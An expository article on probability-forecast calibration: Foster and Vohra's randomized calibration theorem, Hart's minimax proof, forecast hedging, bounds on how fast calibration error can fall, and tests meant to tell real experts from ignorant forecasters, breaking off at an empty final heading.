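# Foster and Vohra's calibration theorem and calibrated AI predictors

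## Calibration, and why a fixed forecasting rule cannot guarantee it

Calibration is a standard for judging probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days given a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes can meet this standard on any sequence of events, with no knowledge of what produces them. They also showed that for any forecaster who does not randomize, there is some sequence on which the forecasts are poorly calibrated. Both results apply to any source of probabilities, whether a meteorologist, a betting market or an AI model.

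It takes a long record to refute forecasts of a 70% chance of rain, since rain and dry weather on any single day are both compatible with such a forecast. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tally of ten-year predictions from 1985 to 2005. Optimists gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that came about 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came about 12% of the time. Such forecasts mislead anyone who acts on them without first studying the forecaster's habits. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give the example of a traveller who lands in a new city and hears the local rain forecast. If forecasts everywhere are calibrated, the traveller can follow the same rule in every city, such as carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 70%.

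### The calibration score

Take a record of T days, and write 1 for a day with rain and 0 for a dry one. For each forecast value p, let n(p) be the number of days on which the forecaster used it. Let q(p) be the observed frequency, the fraction of those n(p) days on which it rained. An accurate p would have meant rain on p · n(p) of them. The gap is the actual number of rainy days minus that figure:

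G(p) = n(p) · (q(p) − p)

A positive gap means that it rained more often than the forecasts implied. The gap can be calculated the same way for any yes-or-no events. Foster and Hart reproduce the news site FiveThirtyEight's published record of its own forecasts up to June 2019. The site had given a chance of about 10% on 107,962 occasions, and the event happened on 9% of them. The gap was therefore negative by roughly a thousand events, but the error was only one percentage point.

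The calibration score K averages the errors over all the values in use, and each value counts in proportion to how often the forecaster used it:

K = Σ (n(p)/T) · |q(p) − p|

K therefore equals the sum of the absolute gaps divided by T. The sum itself, T · K, is the cumulative calibration error. A forecasting method is calibrated on a sequence if K approaches 0 as T grows.

Many papers square the distances:

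squared score = Σ (n(p)/T) · (q(p) − p)²

Hart (2022) notes in *Calibrated Forecasts* that the squared score always lies between K² and K, so K and the squared score approach zero together. But a forecaster who is ten percentage points off at every forecast value has a K of 0.1 and a squared score of 0.01.

All of this assumes that forecast values repeat. If a forecaster never repeated a value, every n(p) would be 1 and every observed frequency would be 0 or 1. The usual remedy is to restrict forecasts to a finite list, such as the multiples of 10% that many weather forecasters already use.

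### What the calibration score leaves out

Suppose dry and rainy days alternate, coded as 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. One forecaster announces 50% every day. Over any even number of days, it rains on exactly half, so q(50%) equals 0.5 and the calibration score is 0. Another forecaster announces 0% before each dry day and 100% before each rainy one. The observed frequencies are 0 and 1, so the calibration score is again 0. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, use such a pair to argue that calibration alone cannot identify an expert, because the first forecaster need not have noticed anything about the weather to match the score of the second, who has plainly understood it.

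The Brier score, introduced in 1950, does distinguish the two forecasters. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The forecaster who always says 50% is off by 0.5 every day and scores 0.25, while the other is never off and scores 0.

A short calculation connects the two scores. On a day with forecast p and outcome a, the error a − p is the sum of a − q(p) and q(p) − p. Square this sum and average it over all the days with forecast p. The cross term vanishes, because a − q(p) averages to zero on those days. What remains is the variance of the outcomes, which for zeros and ones is q(p)(1 − q(p)), plus the squared error (q(p) − p)². Weighting each value by its frequency of use gives

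Brier score = Σ (n(p)/T) · q(p)(1 − q(p)) + Σ (n(p)/T) · (q(p) − p)²

The second sum is the squared calibration score. The first is the refinement score, which measures how well the forecasts separate days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely; lower is better. It depends only on which days share a forecast, not on the forecast's value. "Always 50%" puts all the days in one group, half of them rainy, so its refinement score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Foster and Vohra consider two more forecasters, which cover the remaining combinations of calibration and refinement on the same alternating weather.

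| Forecasts for 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Calibration score K | Squared calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 90%, 10%, 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Always 70% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The forecaster who alternates between 10% and 90% is miscalibrated but far more useful than the calibrated one who always says 50%. Anyone who noticed the pattern could replace 10% with 0% and 90% with 100% and have perfect forecasts. The constant 50% forecasts can't be improved this way because they are the same whether or not the event happens.

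A forecaster can have a high refinement score because the events are hard to predict. Foster and Hart point out that if rain were an independent fair coin toss each day, about half the days in every group would be rainy however the forecaster sorted them, and the score would stay near 0.25. The score can therefore be used to rank two forecasters of the same events, but not to compare someone forecasting coin tosses with someone forecasting tides, which are much more predictable.

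The Brier score also differs from the calibration score in being a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the probability it believes. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is b and announces c, the expected penalty is b(1 − c)² + (1 − b)c², which simplifies to b(1 − b) + (c − b)². Only the last term depends on the announcement, and it is smallest at c = b. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would do better to exaggerate. The calibration score has a different flaw, because a forecaster who knows that the weather alternates can withhold that knowledge by saying 50% every day and incur no penalty. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) shows that every proper scoring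 rule splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, each with its own measure of distance, so the separation is not specific to squared error.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

In 1982, Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian forecaster assigns probability one to its own calibration in the long run. Such a forecaster starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over all possible weather histories, and makes each day's forecast by conditioning the prior on what has happened so far. Coherence means that its probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody can offer it a set of bets that it considers individually fair but is certain to lose money on overall. The theorem seems to show that sound reasoning is enough to secure calibration.

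Today's forecast is the expected value of today's outcome under the forecaster's distribution, given everything known yesterday. The error, outcome minus forecast, therefore has expected value zero whatever happened before. Errors accumulate like winnings in a fair game with bounded stakes, where the average winnings per round tend to zero. This also holds for a subset of the rounds, as long as the decision to count each round uses only what was known before it. (With hindsight, one could count only the dry days and make the forecasts look too high.) In particular, the average error tends to zero over the days when the forecast was close to 30%, so it rains on about 30% of them.

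The expectations in this argument and the "probability one" in its conclusion all come from the forecaster's own distribution. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's article, described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated. If it actually rains on half of the odd days and half of the even days, it rains on half of the days with a 100% forecast and half of the days with a 0% forecast, so the calibration score is 1/2. The theorem still holds, because the person's prior gave this weather probability zero.

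Dawid showed that if some process in the forecaster's model really generates the weather, and the prior rules out none of the model's processes, then under mild conditions the forecasts approach the true probabilities and are in fact calibrated. A forecaster with a false model can also be calibrated, but only by luck. Suppose a forecaster treats days as tosses of a coin with unknown bias and starts with a uniform prior. After r rainy days out of n, the forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). On the alternating sequence, the forecasts rounded to the nearest percent settle at 50% and are calibrated, even though the days don't behave like coin tosses.

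Dawid regarded the theorem as an embarrassment for coherence. Real forecasters turn out to be miscalibrated, but a coherent forecaster has to dismiss that possibility in advance. If it corrects its forecasts because of a bad record, it abandons the distribution it started from. The conflict would disappear if some prior were calibrated on every possible sequence. Dawid doubted that such a prior exists but did not think it impossible.

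### The forecasting game

Requiring calibration on every sequence means assuming nothing about how the weather is generated. The literature therefore models forecasting as a game between two players, Forecaster and Nature. In each period, Forecaster states a probability and Nature picks the outcome, 0 or 1. Each sees the other's move only after both have moved, and both remember all earlier moves. Forecaster tries to minimize the calibration score after T periods, while Nature tries to maximize it.

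Nature may fix the whole sequence of outcomes before play begins. At the other extreme, Nature is an adaptive adversary that knows the rule Forecaster uses to turn a history into a forecast, and picks each outcome based on all earlier forecasts and outcomes. This adversary is a worst case rather than a realistic model of weather. A guarantee that holds against it also holds against every milder opponent, including weather that follows some law unknown to Forecaster.

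A deterministic rule assigns exactly one forecast to each possible history. Every Bayesian forecaster of the kind Dawid described uses such a rule, because the prior and the history together determine the forecast. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no such rule is calibrated on every sequence. In the proof, it rains with probability f(p) whenever the forecast is p, where f(p) never equals p. The frequency of rain on days with forecast p then approaches f(p) instead of p. Dawid's 1985 comment on Oakes gives a version without chance, which Vovk (2006) restates in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*. In this version, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

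If Forecaster has used a value p below 1/2, it rained on every day with that forecast, so the observed frequency is 1 and the error is 1 − p, which is more than 1/2. If p is 1/2 or more, it rained on none of those days, so the observed frequency is 0 and the error is p, which is at least 1/2. Every error is therefore at least 1/2, and so is any weighted average of the errors. After any number of periods T, the calibration score is at least 1/2 and the cumulative calibration error is at least T/2, so more data do not help.

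Suppose Nature uses this strategy against a reasonable rule: Forecaster says 50% on the first day and afterwards announces the exact frequency of rain so far. The first day is dry. The frequency is now 0%, so it rains the next day, which brings the frequency back to 50%, so the day after is dry again. Writing 1 for rain and 0 for dry, the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, on which "always 50%" has a perfect calibration score. Against "always 50%", Nature would have chosen permanent drought. The sequence that defeats a rule depends on the rule, and for any given sequence some rule predicts it perfectly. Vovk observes that the damaging sequence looks computable, yet the algorithm it is built to defeat is always wrong.

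The example also shows how much the impossibility depends on scoring each forecast value separately, as ordinary calibration does. Forecaster's forecasts on odd and even days get closer over time, but they still count as separate values. Foster and Hart (2022) show in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* that deterministic rules can satisfy a gentler score that blends neighbouring forecasts.

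Belot argues in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that the bad sequences are not rare. For any deterministic rule, the sequences on which it is calibrated form a meagre set, which is topology's notion of a negligible set. The proof reuses Nature's strategy. After any finite stretch of weather, however well calibrated the forecasts have been, Nature can make it rain exactly on the days with forecasts below 50%, and continue until the average error is at least 1/4 either on those days or on the rest. It can repeat this without end. Dawid had a partial reply: any computable Bayesian forecaster assigns probability zero to the set of sequences that defeat every computable rule. Meagreness and probability zero are different notions of smallness, and neither determines how often a forecaster will meet such a sequence in practice.

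The impossibility proof requires that Nature can work out the forecast before choosing the outcome. Nature can do this against a deterministic Forecaster even when both move simultaneously, because it knows the rule and the history and can compute today's forecast from them. If the Forecaster instead draws the forecast at random, and the draw stays hidden until Nature has chosen, the impossibility no longer holds. But if Nature learns the number before choosing, then, as Foster and Hart note, it can again make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and the calibration score is at least 1/2.

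## The theorem, its proof and how fast the error can fall

Forecaster can guarantee calibration, which was impossible before, if it can hide its random draw until Nature has moved. As Foster and Vohra state the theorem, there is a randomized forecasting rule such that, for every ε > 0 and every sequence of outcomes, the calibration score falls below ε with probability greater than 1 − ε once enough periods have passed. The same rule works for every sequence, so Forecaster does not have to guess what kind of weather it faces.

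The guarantee holds even against an adaptive Nature, who may know the probability that Forecaster will draw each possible number today, but not the draw itself. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe this opponent in *Faster online calibration without randomization* as one who sees all of the forecaster's activity except the randomization.

In a slightly stronger version of the theorem, the score tends to zero almost surely, meaning with probability one. In Dawid's theorem, that probability was only the Bayesian forecaster's own opinion about the weather. Here it is the probability of Forecaster's random draws, which Forecaster controls. Whatever the weather, the set of draws for which the guarantee fails has probability zero.

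Many readers did not believe the theorem. According to Hart, editors rejected Foster and Vohra's paper many times without sending it to referees, because they thought such a theorem had to be wrong. The journal article appeared seven years after the 1991 technical report.

### Hart's minimax proof

Hart found a short proof in 1995, during a lecture that Foster gave in Jerusalem. It starts from an easier problem. Suppose Forecaster knows Nature's strategy, which may involve chance. Forecaster can then work out the probability of rain each day from the strategy and the history so far. It rounds that probability to a grid of N values, 1/(2N), 3/(2N), …, (2N − 1)/(2N), so that forecasts repeat. For N = 10 the grid is 5%, 15%, …, 95%.

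Write p for the true probability on some day, c for the rounded forecast and a for the outcome. The day's error has two parts:

a − c = (a − p) + (p − c)

The part p − c comes from rounding. Every probability lies within 1/(2N) of a grid value, so rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the calibration score.

The part a − p is chance. Its expected value is zero whatever happened before, and its variance is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. Errors on different days are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Over n days with the same forecast, the chance errors therefore sum to about ½√n at most, in expectation. The total over all N forecast values is largest when Forecaster uses each of them equally often, on T/N days, and then it is N · ½√(T/N) = ½√(NT). Dividing by T gives a contribution to the score of

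½ · √(N/T)

which equals 1/(2N) when T = N³ and is smaller for longer records. Rounding and chance together cost at most 1/N.

So for every strategy of Nature, Forecaster has a reply that keeps the expected score to 1/N. The theorem requires a single strategy that does this against every strategy of Nature, and the existence of one does not follow in general. Hart compares this to the fact that every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem makes the inference valid in games with finitely many strategies if the players may randomize. The forecasting game has finitely many strategies because it has T days, N possible forecasts and two possible outcomes.

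Neither condition can be dropped. If two players each name an integer and the higher one wins, a player who knows the other's choice can beat it, but no way of choosing without that knowledge guarantees a win, because there are infinitely many integers. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side, that player can match any known choice but has no fixed choice that always wins. A forecaster who cannot randomize is in the same position as that player.

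The minimax theorem gives Forecaster a random choice among complete plans for all T days. A theorem Kuhn proved in 1953 converts this into a fresh random draw each day, with odds that depend on the history.

The expected score is at most 10% after 1,000 periods with N = 10, and at most 1% after a million with N = 100. Hart also gives a tighter calculation, using the fact that outcomes vary less when the probability is near 0 or 1, which reduces the periods needed to 760 and 676,600. These bounds apply to the average score over the random draws, so a single run can do worse.

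The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Solving the game directly is infeasible because, with ten forecast values and 1,000 days, Forecaster has 10^(2^1000 − 1) deterministic plans to mix, even counting only those that depend just on past weather.

### Forecast hedging

Foster and Hart give an algorithm for yes-or-no events that a person could run by hand. Forecaster only has to record the gap at each forecast value. Each day, Forecaster chooses a forecast whose error will tend to offset past errors, whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart call this forecast hedging.

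Let S be the sum of the squared gaps. If the forecast is c and the outcome is a, the gap at c changes from G(c) to G(c) + a − c, so S changes by

2 · G(c) · (a − c) + (a − c)²

The last term is at most 1 per period, so it adds at most T over T periods. This is negligible because S only has to be small compared with T². The algorithm is therefore designed to keep the first-order change, G(c) · (a − c), from being positive.

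If some value on the grid has a gap of exactly zero, Forecaster announces that value and the first-order change is zero. Otherwise the gap at 0% must be positive, since the only possible error there is more rain than forecast, and the gap at 100% must be negative. So somewhere on the grid, a value with a positive gap is directly below a value with a negative gap. Forecaster randomizes between these two values, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

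In a hypothetical example, the grid is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1. It rained on both days with a forecast of 0.25, where the forecasts implied half a rainy day in total, so the gap is +1.5. It stayed dry on both days with a forecast of 0.5, so the gap there is −1. None of the grid's gaps is zero. Forecaster then says 0.25 with probability 1/(1.5 + 1) = 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6.

| Outcome | Change if the forecast is 0.25 | Change if the forecast is 0.5 | Expected change |
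|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.4 × 1.125 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Dry | 1.5 × (−0.25) = −0.375 | −1 × (−0.5) = 0.5 | −0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 |

The expected change is 0.15 whether or not it rains, so Nature gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. If Nature could see the draw, it would make it rain after 0.25 and keep it dry after 0.5, and the expected change would be 0.75. The remaining 0.15 comes from the 0.25 gap between the two forecasts (0.4 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.15), and a finer grid makes it smaller.

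Foster and Hart get a better guarantee by replacing the gap with the error per day, q(p) − p. In the example these errors are +0.75 and −0.5, and the probabilities are the same because Forecaster has used each value twice. On a grid with spacing 1/N, this variant keeps the expected score to at most 1/(2N) in the long run, while with gaps the score may stay as high as the order of 1/√N. No method can guarantee less than 1/(2N) on that grid. If it rains each day with an independent chance of 1/(2N), the true probability lies halfway between the two lowest forecasts, so every forecast is off by at least 1/(2N). To push the score toward zero, Forecaster has to move to finer grids as the record grows.

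The algorithm uses no evidence about tomorrow, such as clouds or the season. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it instead chooses today's forecast to offset calibration errors in earlier ones. They suggest that this may make the good calibration of election forecasters and betting markets less mysterious, although they do not think that such forecasters hedge on purpose.

A forecaster who does know something about the outcomes can also backcast. In *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, Qiao and Valiant (2020) give an example in which the first third of the outcomes are fair coin tosses, the next third are all 1 and the last third are all 0. The forecaster knows this and says 50% throughout the tosses. Suppose 1 happens to come up slightly less than half the time. The forecaster can keep saying 50% in the second third, though the outcome is certain to be 1, until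 half of the outcomes forecast at 50% have been 1, and then switch to 100%. The final calibration score is zero. An honest forecaster, who would have said 100% from the start of the second third, is left with the error from the coin tosses.

### Forecasts that Nature sees in advance

Forecast hedging fails if Nature sees the forecast before choosing the outcome. Foster and Hart show that Forecaster can still succeed, without randomizing, if the score doesn't treat nearby forecasts, such as 69.9% and 70%, as unrelated.

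Suppose that forecasts alternate between 49.9% and 50%, and that it rains after every 49.9% and never after 50%. The ordinary calibration score is about 0.5, close to what a forecaster would get by announcing 100% every day when it rains on half of them. Pooling the two forecasts leaves almost no error, because the average forecast is 49.95% and it rains on 50% of days.

Foster and Hart pool forecasts smoothly by dividing each one among several bins. With bins centred on 40% and 50%, for example, a forecast of 47% might count 0.3 toward the lower bin and 0.7 toward the upper. The shares add up to 1 and change continuously as the forecast changes. A bin's gap is the sum of the daily errors, each multiplied by the bin's share of that day's forecast. The score is the sum of the absolute gaps divided by T. A rule is continuously calibrated if this score tends to zero for every such system of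 bins, whatever the outcomes.

For yes-or-no events and one system of bins, let H(c) be the average of the bin gaps, weighted by the share that a forecast of c would put in each bin. H is continuous because the shares vary continuously with c.

- If H(0) is zero or negative, forecast 0.
- If H(1) is zero or positive, forecast 1.
- Otherwise H is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it crosses zero somewhere in between. Forecast a value where it does.

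In each case H(c) · (a − c) is at most zero for both outcomes. This holds with certainty, not just on average, so it doesn't matter whether Nature has seen c. The sum of the squared bin gaps grows by at most 1 per period, so after T periods no bin has a gap larger than √T. For events with more than two outcomes, Foster and Hart replace the zero crossing with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Computer scientists believe that such fixed points are generally much harder to compute than minimax strategies.

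Continuous calibration is weaker than ordinary calibration, which implies it. Foster and Hart argue that the difference hardly matters to people who respond gradually to forecasts, since they would treat 49.9% and 50% almost alike. It could matter a great deal to someone who acts on a sharp cutoff. In the alternating example, a traveller who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is 50% or higher would be wrong every day.

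Forecasts that stay calibrated even when revealed in advance are useful when they influence the events they predict. Foster and Hart study a repeated game in which all players see the same forecast of everyone's behaviour and respond to it. With continuously calibrated forecasts and nearly optimal responses, play is close to a Nash equilibrium in most periods, so no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. The result for randomized forecasts with ordinary calibration is weaker. Only the long-run average of play approaches an equilibrium, and it is a correlated equilibrium, in which a common signal may coordinate the players' choices.

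### How fast the error can fall

Hart's proof gives a score of about T^(−1/3) after T periods, and so a cumulative calibration error of about T^(2/3). For more than two decades nobody found a better guarantee. Fair coin tosses provide an easy lower bound. Even if a forecaster correctly says 50% every time, the number of heads will typically differ from T/2 by about 0.4 · √T, or 400 in a million tosses. No method can therefore guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √T.

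An error of T^(2/3) under honest forecasting does not prove that T^(2/3) is the true rate, because less informative forecasts can have a lower cumulative error. Suppose Nature runs through T^(1/3) different rain probabilities and spends T^(2/3) days on each. A forecaster who reports these probabilities honestly picks up a chance error of about T^(1/3) at each value, or about T^(2/3) in total. Qiao and Valiant point out that a forecaster who knows the plan can instead announce the overall average every day, with an error of about √T.

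A better lower bound thus has to deal with both forecasters who lump days together and forecasters who cover up old errors, and Qiao and Valiant have a device for each. A forecaster who announces the overall average during a long run of low probabilities builds up a large gap. Nature can then drop its plan and repeat a single outcome until the end, chosen so that at least half of the accumulated error cannot be undone. To keep forecasters from covering up errors, Nature changes the odds. If it has rained too often on the days with a 50% forecast, Nature raises the chance of rain to 75%, so that more 50% forecasts would tend to widen the gap. If it has rained too rarely, Nature lowers the chance to 25%. Nature cannot repeat this move indefinitely, because the available range of probabilities halves each time and is soon too narrow to matter. The actual construction protects a substantial share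 of the errors from repair, but not all of them, and yields a lower bound of T^0.528.

Their proof reduces forecasting to a two-player board game with a row of cells, one for each forecast value. Nature points at an empty cell, and Forecaster puts a plus in it if it rained too often for that forecast, or a minus if it rained too rarely. Forecaster may also erase pluses to the right of the chosen cell and minuses to its left. A plus can be erased because, if the true chance of rain is now lower than that cell's forecast, using the forecast again tends to shrink the gap. The signs left at the end represent errors that Forecaster could not repair.

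Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, let the players reuse emptied cells and showed that good strategies for Forecaster in this game translate into good forecasting methods. Their strategy repeatedly splits the board in half. When Nature moves from the left half to the right, every minus on the left disappears, so Forecaster can place more minuses on the right, and fewer pluses survive. This reduced the cumulative error to T^(2/3 − δ) for some positive δ that the proof does not specify. The paper also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, using a Nature that picks the outcomes without looking at any forecasts.

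Dagan and colleagues' proof relies on the minimax theorem, so it did not provide a practical algorithm. Zhang (2026) supplied one in July 2026, in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*. The algorithm feeds estimates of the unknown rain probabilities into Dagan and colleagues' procedure and corrects for the difference between the estimates and the outcomes. "Efficient" here means that the running time is bounded by a power of T, roughly T^(7/2), which is 10^21 steps for a million periods. In October, Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, used another existence proof to establish the first bound with a definite exponent below 2/3, T^0.662942288.

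| Bound on the cumulative error | Kind | Value for T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| √T, from coin tosses | Lower | 1,000 |
| T^0.528, Qiao and Valiant | Lower | about 1,470 |
| T^0.54389, Dagan and colleagues | Lower | about 1,830 |
| T^0.66294, Dai and Fishelson | Upper | about 9,500 |
| T^(2/3), Foster and Vohra | Upper | 10,000 |

The recent gain is tiny in practice. If the constants were equal, the new upper bound would be half the old one only after about 10^81 periods. The gain is interesting because it shows that 2/3 is not a natural limit. The true exponent lies between 0.544 and 0.663, and 0.544 was still the best known lower bound in November 2026.

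The best possible rate is known for two related problems. If Forecaster accepts a fixed tolerance ε and does not refine its grid, the error beyond that tolerance shrinks like 1/√T, a rate that Gupta and Ramdas proved cannot be improved in general. The second problem starts from an existing predictor. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) shows that bringing the calibration score down to ε, while letting the squared error rise by no more than ε², takes about 1/ε³ periods, and that no method can do it in fewer, apart from constant factors. Calibration alone takes only about 1/ε^2.967 periods by Dai and Fishelson's bound, so preserving the predictor's accuracy takes slightly longer.

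The rate is also settled for smooth calibration, which is closely related to continuous calibration. Smooth calibration weights each period's error by a slowly varying function of the forecast, using the function that makes the total error largest. Methods with an error of about √T over T periods have existed since 2024. One of them, published by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in 2025, is deterministic and guarantees that changing the forecasts by a total of at most 2√T + 1 would make them perfectly calibrated. Over a million periods, that is an average change of at most about 0.2 percentage points per forecast.

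Coin tosses cannot show that √T is the best possible rate for smooth calibration, because a forecaster can offset chance errors by shading its forecasts slightly above or below 50%, and the error then grows only like a power of log T. In November 2026, Ji and Gu (2026) proved that √T is the best possible rate in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, using ideas that came partly from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. In their construction, the chance of rain rises whenever it has rained more than forecast and falls whenever it has rained less. To bring the running total of errors back to zero, a forecaster must then give probabilities that are too high when they are above 50% and too low when they are below it, which adds to the smooth calibration error. If the forecaster instead lets the running total drift to √T/3, the construction repeats one outcome for the rest of the game so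 that the total cannot shrink. Either way, the expected error is at least (9/155)√T.

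## What passing a statistical test proves, from calibration to outcome indistinguishability

A forecaster can pass a calibration test by forecast hedging, which requires no knowledge of the weather. Foster and Vohra therefore concluded that the test cannot distinguish an expert from someone who knows nothing. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists then looked for tests that an expert would pass and an ignorant forecaster would fail.

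### Checking rules

Suppose the outcomes run 0, 0, 1, 1 and then repeat, and a forecaster says 50% every day. The calibration score is 0. Checking odd and even days separately doesn't reveal a problem either, because the outcome is 1 on half of each. But the outcome is always 1 on days that follow two 0s, when the forecast is still 50%.

"Days that follow two 0s" is a checking rule, which selects days using only past data. A rule may also depend on the current forecast, for example by selecting even days with a forecast below 50%. Forecasts satisfy a rule if their average on the selected days matches the frequency of 1 on those days. To satisfy the rule about two 0s on this sequence, forecasts have to average close to 100% on the selected days. Forecasts therefore have to reflect a pattern in the data to satisfy a rule that fits it.

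Any short list of rules will miss some simple patterns, but an ignorant forecaster can satisfy even an infinite list if it is countable, meaning that the rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that for any such list, some randomized method satisfies every rule in the long run, on every sequence of outcomes. The list can include every rule that a computer program could carry out. Forecasts that satisfied all possible rules, which are too many to number, would also have to agree with the true probabilities of future events, and an ignorant forecaster cannot achieve that.

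Probability theory predicts more than frequencies. For a fair coin, it also predicts how widely the running proportion of heads should swing around one half, and a sequence can have the right frequencies but the wrong swings. In *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, Vovk and Shafer (2005) cover such checks by adding a third player, Sceptic, who starts with one unit of money and bets at the odds the forecasts imply. Sceptic may never go into debt. Each betting strategy is a test, and the forecasts fail it if Sceptic becomes infinitely rich. If Forecaster knows the strategy and can randomize, it can prevent this whatever Nature does. Because such forecasts succeed however events turn out, Vovk and Shafer suggest calling them "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future".

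### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, went further and covered finite tests of every form. The theorem has four premises:

- The test gives a verdict, pass or fail, after a fixed number of periods.
- It uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes observed.
- It passes the truth: whatever process generates the outcomes, a forecaster who announces the correct probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
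- The forecaster knows the test, can randomize and has unlimited computing power.

Under these premises, some forecasting method ignorantly passes the test: on every sequence of outcomes, it passes with probability at least 1 − ε.

A one-day test shows why it is so restrictive to require that a test pass an expert who knows the true probabilities. Suppose the test must pass such an expert with probability 95%. It can't fail a forecast of 50% when it rains, because an expert for whom 50% was correct would then fail half the time. The same is true if the day is dry, so anyone who says 50% passes. For longer tests, Sandroni adapted the minimax argument behind the calibration theorem, replacing the goal of a low calibration score with the goal of passing the test.

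Keeping the test secret does not solve the problem. If the tester picks at random from several tests that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass, the random choice is itself such a test, so the theorem still applies. Proper scoring rules don't solve it either when there is only one forecaster, because the tester can't set a pass mark without knowing what score an expert would get, and that depends on how predictable the weather is. Foster and Vohra take the theorem as evidence against the idea that data alone can verify a theory.

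### Tests that escape the theorem

Dekel and Feinberg (2006) dropped the fixed deadline and let the tester inspect the whole forecasting algorithm, including the forecasts it would have made after histories that never occurred. Such an algorithm defines a probability distribution over infinite histories. Their test assigns each distribution a small set of histories that has probability one under that distribution and probability zero under almost all others. The forecaster passes if the actual history belongs to the set. Olszewski and Sandroni found that a randomizing forecaster could still pass the original version, but later versions prevent this. Some of them reject an ignorant forecaster at a finite date, but Foster and Vohra note that the date depends on the forecaster and can be extremely remote.

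The unrealized forecasts are essential here. In 2008 Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can match a true expert on every Borel test that looks only at actual forecasts and outcomes, even if the test can run forever. Borel tests include practically any test someone could write down explicitly.

Another solution is to restrict which processes can generate the data, so that the test no longer has to pass every possible true theory. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues assumed that a forecaster can learn the process from data and will, by some date, have learned enough to predict long-run frequencies. In their test, the forecaster must name that date in advance. An expert passes and an uninformed forecaster cannot, but the test also rejects anyone whose correct theory is outside the permitted class.

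A tester can also compare rival forecasters. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) check whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when the others made particular forecasts. If one repeatedly says 30% on days when another says 60%, the observed frequency on those days can match only one of them. An ignorant forecaster that doesn't know its rival's method cannot prepare for this comparison. If it knows both the method and how the tester will compare them, it faces a known test, and Sandroni's theorem applies again. The comparison also needs an expert among the rivals. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if nobody knows the truth, they can all pass with false forecasts.

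### The factoring test

Sandroni's theorem says that a suitable method exists, but not how long it takes to run. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, constructed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving very hard computational problems. A version based on factoring, which Fortnow and Vohra's 2006 version spells out, works as follows:

1. Read the outcomes as binary code for a whole number m followed by a list of other numbers.
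2. If the list is not the prime factorization of m, pass the forecaster.
3. If it is, as with 15 followed by 5 and 3, multiply the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the successive digits of the list. Pass the forecaster if the product is at least ε, and otherwise fail it.

An expert who knows Nature's odds will probably pass the test. The expert fails only when Nature chooses a factorization that had a probability of less than ε given m. For each m, this happens with probability less than ε, so the overall probability of failing is also below ε.

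An ignorant forecaster has to pass the test on every sequence, including, for any chosen m, one that gives m followed by its correct factorization. Once it has seen m, its forecasts must therefore give the factorization a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor m by drawing digits at random from the forecasts and checking the result by multiplication. If ε is 1%, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of finding the factorization.

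Many commercial encryption schemes rely on the assumption that factoring large numbers is infeasible. Fortnow and Vohra also give a test that doesn't depend on this assumption. To pass it without knowing the process that generates the outcomes, a forecaster would have to solve PSPACE-hard problems, which are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

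These tests work because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A calibration test gives the tester no such advantage, because a forecaster can pass it by hedging, which only requires a record of the gaps between past forecasts and outcomes. Foster and Vohra conclude that the complexity of both the test and the forecaster matters, and that passing a simple test is weak evidence for a forecaster far more complicated than the test.

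### Outcome indistinguishability

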